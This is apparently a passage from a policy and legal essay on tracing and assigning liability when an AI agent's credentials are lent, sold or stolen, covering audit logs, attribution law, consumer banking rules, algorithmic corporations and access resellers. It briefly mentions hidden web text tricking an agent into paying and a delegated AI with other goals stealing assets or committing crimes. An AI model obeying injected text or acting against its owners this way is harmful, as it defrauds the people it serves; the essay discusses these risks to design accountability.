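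*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August, describes how cancelled credentials linked the attack to OpenAI. After its internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some of OpenAI's credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. A service that cancels a credential should therefore record why and promptly tell the registered holder, who may be a victim or the principal behind the attack.

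### Why a trail stops short of the principal

Reid and colleagues describe three ways in which a company can identify the agent at fault and still not find its principal. Several agents may share a service account, an agent may serve several people without recording who asked for each task, or an agent may have its own identity that the company's systems don't connect to anyone accountable. Companies can fix all three problems with existing standards, by giving each agent its own credential, recording who requested each task and naming an owner when they register an agent.

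These fixes would have made little difference to MJ Rathbun, because no company was managing it, and they don't cover Mara's lease, because she submits Dan's orders herself. Reid and colleagues exclude cases where someone deliberately breaks the agreed rules, so their framework handles careless record-keeping much better than collusion.

Sometimes the agent at fault is also hard to identify. The records may have gaps, or be complete but too complicated to show which step was decisive. In other cases no single step was decisive, because several agents each acted reasonably but their combined actions caused harm. More logging won't settle those cases, so the companies involved should agree in advance who will answer for the outcome.

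### What a log must hold

To support all three tests of accountability, a log needs more than a list of actions.

| Test | What to record |
|---|---|
| Tracing the action | The particular running agent, its principal at that moment, the credential it used, any agents in between, and the account that gave the instruction |
| Explaining it | The task in the principal's own words, the permission then in force, the model that answered, the outside text the agent had read, and any human approval |
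| Applying a sanction | A reference to the principal's identity check, the date of any change of owner, and any deposit or insurance |

The log must also survive a principal who wants to destroy it. Hood proposes a hash chain, in which each record contains a hash of the one before. If Mara alters Tuesday's record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in Wednesday's. But deleting the most recent records leaves no mismatch, and if she controls the signing key and holds the only copy, she could rebuild the whole chain. She could prevent suspicion by giving an outsider the latest hash every day. If someone deletes data, though, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, a hash can't restore it. For high-stakes agents, someone else should hold an encrypted copy of the log itself.

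Hood would treat any break in the chain as evidence of forgery or omission. That seems too harsh, since a crash can also lose a record.

When an agent works across several companies, each company has a record of only part of what happened. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company sign the record of what its own agents did, and that a shared identity system connect these records. A company that later presented a different version would contradict the record it signed, although the signature doesn't prove that the record is true.

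The IETF has begun to discuss a common format for such records. In May, Kühlewind (2026) and colleagues from other organisations proposed a session on it in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. According to the proposal, existing logs and authorisation systems each capture part of what happened, but there is no standard way to connect a user's intent with the delegations, permissions and actions that followed. When several companies are involved, it can be hard to establish who started an action, on what authority, and how the agent's permissions changed.

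The IETF declined that request in July, but an AUDIT session took place in November at IETF 127 in San Francisco, according to Flanagan. It was a "Birds of a Feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to explore whether a subject merits a working group. The agenda proposed in May set aside 45 of its 85 minutes for the group's charter, so a finished standard is probably far off.

In another discussion at IETF 127, the OAuth and WIMSE groups returned to the question of whether an identifier names a piece of software or one running copy of it.

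Sweeney (2026), an engineer who commented on the AUDIT proposal, said it would work cleanly with services that use OAuth but must also cover those that accept API keys or browser cookies. The gap is large because about half of the MCP servers in the count cited earlier rely on fixed keys or personal tokens.

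## Who is liable when the credential was lent, sold or stolen

Suppose the trading service's log shows that Mara's agent repeatedly placed and cancelled orders to push up the price of a small company's shares. An investor who bought at the false price lost $40,000, and Mara's account owes the service $5,000. Mara says the orders weren't hers. A court must decide whether they count as hers anyway, and whether she must pay for the harm. Both answers may depend on whether Dan stole her key, rented it or bought it.

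### When an agent's act counts as its user's

Contract law covers the case where Mara tells her agent to buy shares and it does fairly easily. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 (the Maine Legislature's version is *§9414. Automated transaction*) lets two parties' "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. An electronic agent can also make a contract with a person who has reason to know that their own action will complete the deal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI shopping agents can probably commit their users to purchases in this way.

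Section 9, not section 14, governs whose order it was. An electronic signature is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, and evidence of that can include how well the security procedure works. Use of a valid key is therefore evidence that the order was Mara's, but she can rebut it with evidence that the key was stolen.

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf, so Mara's software is a tool, not a legal agent. Dan could be her legal agent. He would have actual authority if he reasonably believed, from what she had said or done, that she wanted him to place the order. Apparent authority depends on what the trading service reasonably believes because of something Mara said or did. If she tells the service that Dan may place orders and later privately tells him to stop, he loses his actual authority but keeps his apparent authority until the service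 has reason to know about the change. A thief normally has neither actual nor apparent authority.

If Mara keeps the key and passes on Dan's orders, she is acting as his legal agent, and he is an "undisclosed principal", meaning the trading service doesn't know about him. American agency law generally lets the service hold both of them to the contract. If Mara falsely said she was trading only for herself, and either of them knew the service would have refused Dan, the service can cancel the contract instead. No technical check can detect this arrangement, but a court can deal with it fairly easily once someone proves it.

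The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, has tried to make the rules on automated contracts more consistent between countries. It adopted a model law in July 2024, as the UN Information Service (2024) reported, but the model has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL sets out these rules for attributing an automated system's action:

1. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, they follow it.
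2. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose.
3. That person can't escape attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.
4. Other law decides what follows from attribution, including who is liable.

Under the second rule, liability falls on the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled it and who benefited. In a lease, these factors point to different people. Mara deployed the agent and set its limits, while Dan chose the trades and kept the profits, so he probably has the stronger link. But the trading service would rely on the first rule, because its terms likely attribute to Mara every order signed with her key. The investor has no contract with Mara, so those terms don't settle the investor's claim.

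An optional article covers surprising actions. If Mara's agent offered $900 for a $9 share, the seller couldn't rely on the offer if Mara could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew or should have known that she didn't expect it. The article can apply when a third party has interfered with the system, but it wouldn't help Mara if Dan's orders looked normal.

Businesses may eventually have standard terms for attributing automated actions. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms written for the European Law Institute, which had not adopted them as of the May draft.

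### Blaming the AI

Mara can no longer defend herself in California by arguing that nobody chose the manipulative strategy and the agent came up with it by itself. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

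The ban does not make Mara automatically liable. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* explains that California already held people responsible for harm caused by a lack of ordinary care. An investor who sues Mara for negligence must still prove that she was careless. Although she can't defend herself by blaming the agent, she can argue that Dan was at fault and ask the court to assign him a share of the responsibility.

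The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "deployer", which it defines as a person or organisation using an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. If Mara trades her own savings, she is probably not a deployer. If she rents out agents as a business, she might be one, and so might customers who use the agents professionally. Most of a deployer's duties concern systems on the Act's high-risk list, which doesn't include share trading.

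The Act also has no rule on who must compensate the investor. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, leaving most such claims to national law. A revised EU directive on defective products covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, but not purely financial losses like the investor's.

### Stolen cards and lent cards

American banking law has long treated stolen cards and codes differently from lent ones. Regulation E protects consumers when someone takes money from their bank account electronically without permission. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, defines a transfer as unauthorised in *§ 1005.2 Definitions* if someone else made it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the customer gave the card or code to, unless the customer has told the bank that this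 person may no longer use it.

The table shows how the rules would apply if $900 disappeared from Mara's bank account and she reported it the next day.

| What happened | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief stole her card | The bank, except for up to $50 |
| A caller posing as the bank tricked her into revealing a login code | The same as for a stolen card |
| A thief found the PIN written on her card | The same, because carelessness doesn't increase her share |
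| She lent her brother the card to spend $100, and he took $900 | Mara, in full |
| She had lent him the card but then told the bank he could no longer use it | The bank, under the same limits as for theft |
| She and Dan arranged the withdrawal and called it theft | Mara, in full |

A consumer who waits more than two business days to report a card theft after learning of it can be liable for up to $500. If she doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it, she may be liable for all losses after that. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that the bank can hold her liable for an unauthorised transfer only if it has already given her certain information, including a summary of these rules and whom to notify. A contract can't take these rights away, according to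 the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*.

Regulation E wouldn't decide Mara's dispute over the shares, because it excludes transfers made mainly to buy or sell regulated securities. It also covers only personal accounts, so a company that loses money through a stolen key usually has much weaker protection. Under the commercial code that American states have adopted, a bank that followed a reasonable, agreed security procedure in good faith can generally charge the company for a fraudulent payment. The company can avoid the charge by proving that the thief wasn't someone it trusted with payments and didn't get the access or information from a source it controlled. If an intruder copied the key from the company's server, the company may bear the loss even if it wasn't careless.

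Regulation E fits AI agents awkwardly. The lending exception applies to a "person", meaning a human being or an organisation. If Mara gives her bank login to an agent on her own computer and it pays the wrong shop, the bank could argue that she made the payment herself with a faulty tool. If another company runs the agent, the bank could argue that she lent her login to that company. But if a hacker steals the login from the company, the CFPB's guidance suggests treating the resulting payment as theft. In the guidance's example, a customer shares bank details with a merchant, and a hacker then breaks into the merchant's computers. Liability is less clear when hidden text on a web page tricks the agent into making the payment, because nobody has stolen the login.

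### Making the registered holder answer first

Parking law in England and Wales shows how a register can establish who should be held liable first. If the operator of a private car park can't find out who was driving, the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 lets it recover an unpaid charge from the vehicle's keeper, provided it has sent the required notices. The law presumes the keeper is the person named on the register unless someone proves otherwise. Keepers can avoid the charge by giving the driver's name and address, and hire companies can pass it on by producing the hire agreement. The keeper of a stolen car owes nothing, but the law presumes the car wasn't stolen unless there is evidence that it was.

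Applied to agents, this rule would require Mara to pay, show that someone stole her key, or name Dan and say where to find him. A hire company that keeps proper records can pass the charge to its customer, but Mara would have to pay it herself if she had rented to a stranger whose real name she never learned. The rule would give her a reason to check who Dan was and keep a record.

Making a keeper pay for serious harm is harder to justify than making them pay a small parking charge. New York nevertheless holds car owners liable for accidents caused by the negligence of anyone driving with their permission, and compulsory insurance helps ensure victims get paid. In 2005, Congress exempted car rental companies from this kind of owner liability unless the company itself was negligent or broke the law. Owners who rent out their agents could seek a similar exemption, but their case would be weak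 if they had hidden the rental from the service.

UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce comes closer to covering a borrowed key. It let the recipient treat a message as coming from the named sender, even if someone else had sent it without permission, when that person's relationship with the named sender had given them access to the sender's means of identification. Dan's lease fits that description well. The recipient lost this protection once it knew, or should have known with reasonable care, that the message was not from the named sender.

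### Stolen key, paid lease, completed sale

Courts have had few chances to apply these rules to AI agents. The table gives the likely results under general principles of American law, though the contract and the facts could change them.

| | Stolen key | Paid lease | Completed sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Mara owe the service $5,000? | Probably not, unless her contract validly makes her answer for thefts | Yes, since she let Dan use the account | Probably, since the service never agreed to replace her with the buyer |
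| Must she compensate the investor? | Only if her own carelessness contributed to the harm | Possibly, if she helped Dan knowingly or should have foreseen the risk | Possibly, for the same reasons |
| What limits her liability for later orders? | Reporting the theft and cancelling the key | Cancelling the key and telling the service about Dan | Telling the service about the sale and cancelling the key |
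| Is Dan liable for the manipulation? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Dan doesn't escape liability by using Mara's name. A court could order him to compensate the investor, and a regulator could fine him. Mara could seek a contribution from him if she had to pay for harm he caused. But these remedies are of little use to anyone who doesn't know who Dan is.

In the lease, Mara can't avoid liability just by showing that Dan exceeded her limits, because the trading service dealt with her account and didn't know about their private agreement. The investor's claim against her is less certain. If Dan had told her that he couldn't pass the identity check, a court might well find that she should have expected trouble. She would have a better defence if she thought she was helping her brother try out a trading program.

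A sale does not release Mara from her contract with the service, because a party can't drop its obligations without the other party's agreement. If the service checks the buyer's identity and accepts the buyer in her place, the buyer should answer for later orders. If Mara sells secretly, she may remain liable long after she has lost practical control of the agent.

Because theft victims face less liability, someone who rents out a key has a reason to claim it was stolen. Regular payments from Dan would undermine that claim, as would a long delay in reporting the theft. But Dan might pay in cash, and many real victims don't notice a copied key for weeks. Regulation E disputes raise the same problem, and there the bank has to prove that the customer authorised the transfer. Requiring people like Mara to prove theft would catch more false claims but would also make more real victims pay.

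### Who pays when Mara can't

A strict liability rule would make the registered holder pay for anything done with the credential, even if the holder wasn't careless. The investor wouldn't have to investigate Mara's dealings with Dan, and anyone tempted by $150 a month would have to consider the risk of owing $40,000. But the rule would ruin some theft victims. An exception for promptly reported thefts would help, though it would bring back the dispute over whether the key was stolen.

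Strict liability also doesn't ensure that Mara can pay. If she has $2,000, the investor can recover at most $2,000 from her. Compulsory insurance could cover the rest. If one agent in a thousand caused $40,000 of harm each year, insurance would cost about $40 a year per agent, before the insurer's expenses and profit. When Dan is abroad and Mara is in the US, strict liability gives the investor someone to sue at home. It helps much less if a broker has recruited Mara in a country where an American judgment is hard to enforce.

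The second option is to make platforms that ignore resale share liability. Suppose the trading service received a report that Mara was advertising her agent for rent and did nothing for a month. A court might find the service and Mara each half responsible for the $40,000 loss. If each owed only its own share, the investor would recover $20,000 from the service and $2,000 from Mara. If the investor could recover the whole loss from either of them, the service would pay the remaining $38,000. California generally allows this full recovery for financial losses.

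Platform liability handles both difficult cases better, because a platform usually has money and a local office even when Mara has neither. The main risk is that platforms would protect themselves by refusing customers who are poor, foreign or hard to check. A duty to sort customers can also be impossible to carry out. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two of its models. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, explains that Anthropic couldn't filter users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the restriction nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. This was a government order, not a damages claim, but a vague duty to prevent all resale could have a similar effect. Holding platforms liable only when they have specific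 evidence of resale and don't act on it would be fairer.

Arbel and colleagues would instead have the AI-run company they propose answer for the agent. This "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, could own property, make contracts and be sued. It would work like this:

1. Identifiable humans own the A-corp and give its digital certificate to an AI manager.
2. The manager can give other AIs narrower permissions, for example to make a particular kind of contract.
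3. The law treats an action as the A-corp's only if it carries the certificate.
4. The A-corp pays for harm from its own assets, and its human owners can also be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

Arbel and colleagues compare sanctioning only humans to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart when an employee commits murder but could not punish the employee. They expect an AI manager to protect the A-corp's certificate because the A-corp's money and computing power help the manager achieve its goals. If the manager gives broad powers to an AI with other goals, that AI could steal the A-corp's assets or commit crimes that the A-corp gets blamed for.

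An A-corp would make it easier to establish which entity acted, but someone could still misuse its certificate. If Mara owned an A-corp and secretly let Dan control its manager, his trades would carry a valid certificate and the register would still name her. The investor could claim against the A-corp without proving who chose the trades. But if the A-corp owned only $500 and Mara had $2,000, the investor would still recover very little, even if the court held both liable.

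Owners could also set up A-corps in countries with weak rules. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, partly because of that risk. Arbel and colleagues think customer demand for trustworthy A-corps and legal conditions on access to American markets and computing power could together reduce the problem. Those conditions would put pressure on an A-corp that needed American customers, but they would do less to stop Dan from running an unregistered agent on a computer abroad.

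### Going after the resellers

Governments can also act against the businesses that collect and resell access. In *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026) describe a Beijing office building where about six tenants sell access to American models through accounts registered abroad and take payment through WeChat or Alipay. They call the trade illegal and argue that the US government has the tools to go after the resellers.

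The available legal measures depend partly on how a reseller got its accounts. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* notes that some transactions may involve crimes such as credit card theft, while other parts of the trade may only break an AI company's terms of service. American law on access device fraud makes it a crime to traffic in stolen account codes with intent to defraud, if the offender obtains at least $1,000 in value within a year. It also covers codes obtained with intent to defraud, which could include codes for accounts opened under false names for resale.

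The case is harder if Mara opened an account honestly and started renting it out a year later. In 2021 the US Supreme Court narrowed the main computer crime law, ruling that people don't violate its ban on exceeding authorised access merely because they have an improper purpose for using information they are entitled to obtain. The AI company could close Mara's account and sue her for breach of contract, but it would have no contract with a reseller who had never agreed to its terms. It would need another claim against the reseller, such as fraud or deliberately causing Mara to break her contract.

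Even with a strong criminal case, the US may be unable to bring a seller in Beijing to trial, because it has no extradition treaty with China. Tremblay finds in the *William & Mary Law Review* that American legal tools have had limited success against Chinese state-sponsored hacking, and that criminal charges have significant drawbacks. Resellers may be easier to disrupt than state-sponsored hackers, because they are private businesses that need customers and a steady supply of accounts. The US could restrict American companies' dealings with named resellers, or seize servers and web addresses within its reach. However, it has little direct control over payments between Chinese customers and sellers on Chinese apps.

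The people behind accounts registered outside China may be easier to pursue. Prosecutors could charge merchants who open these accounts in bulk in countries that cooperate with the US, and AI companies could sue account holders for breach of contract. These cases would be most useful if they led investigators to the brokers, because brokers can easily replace an account holder.
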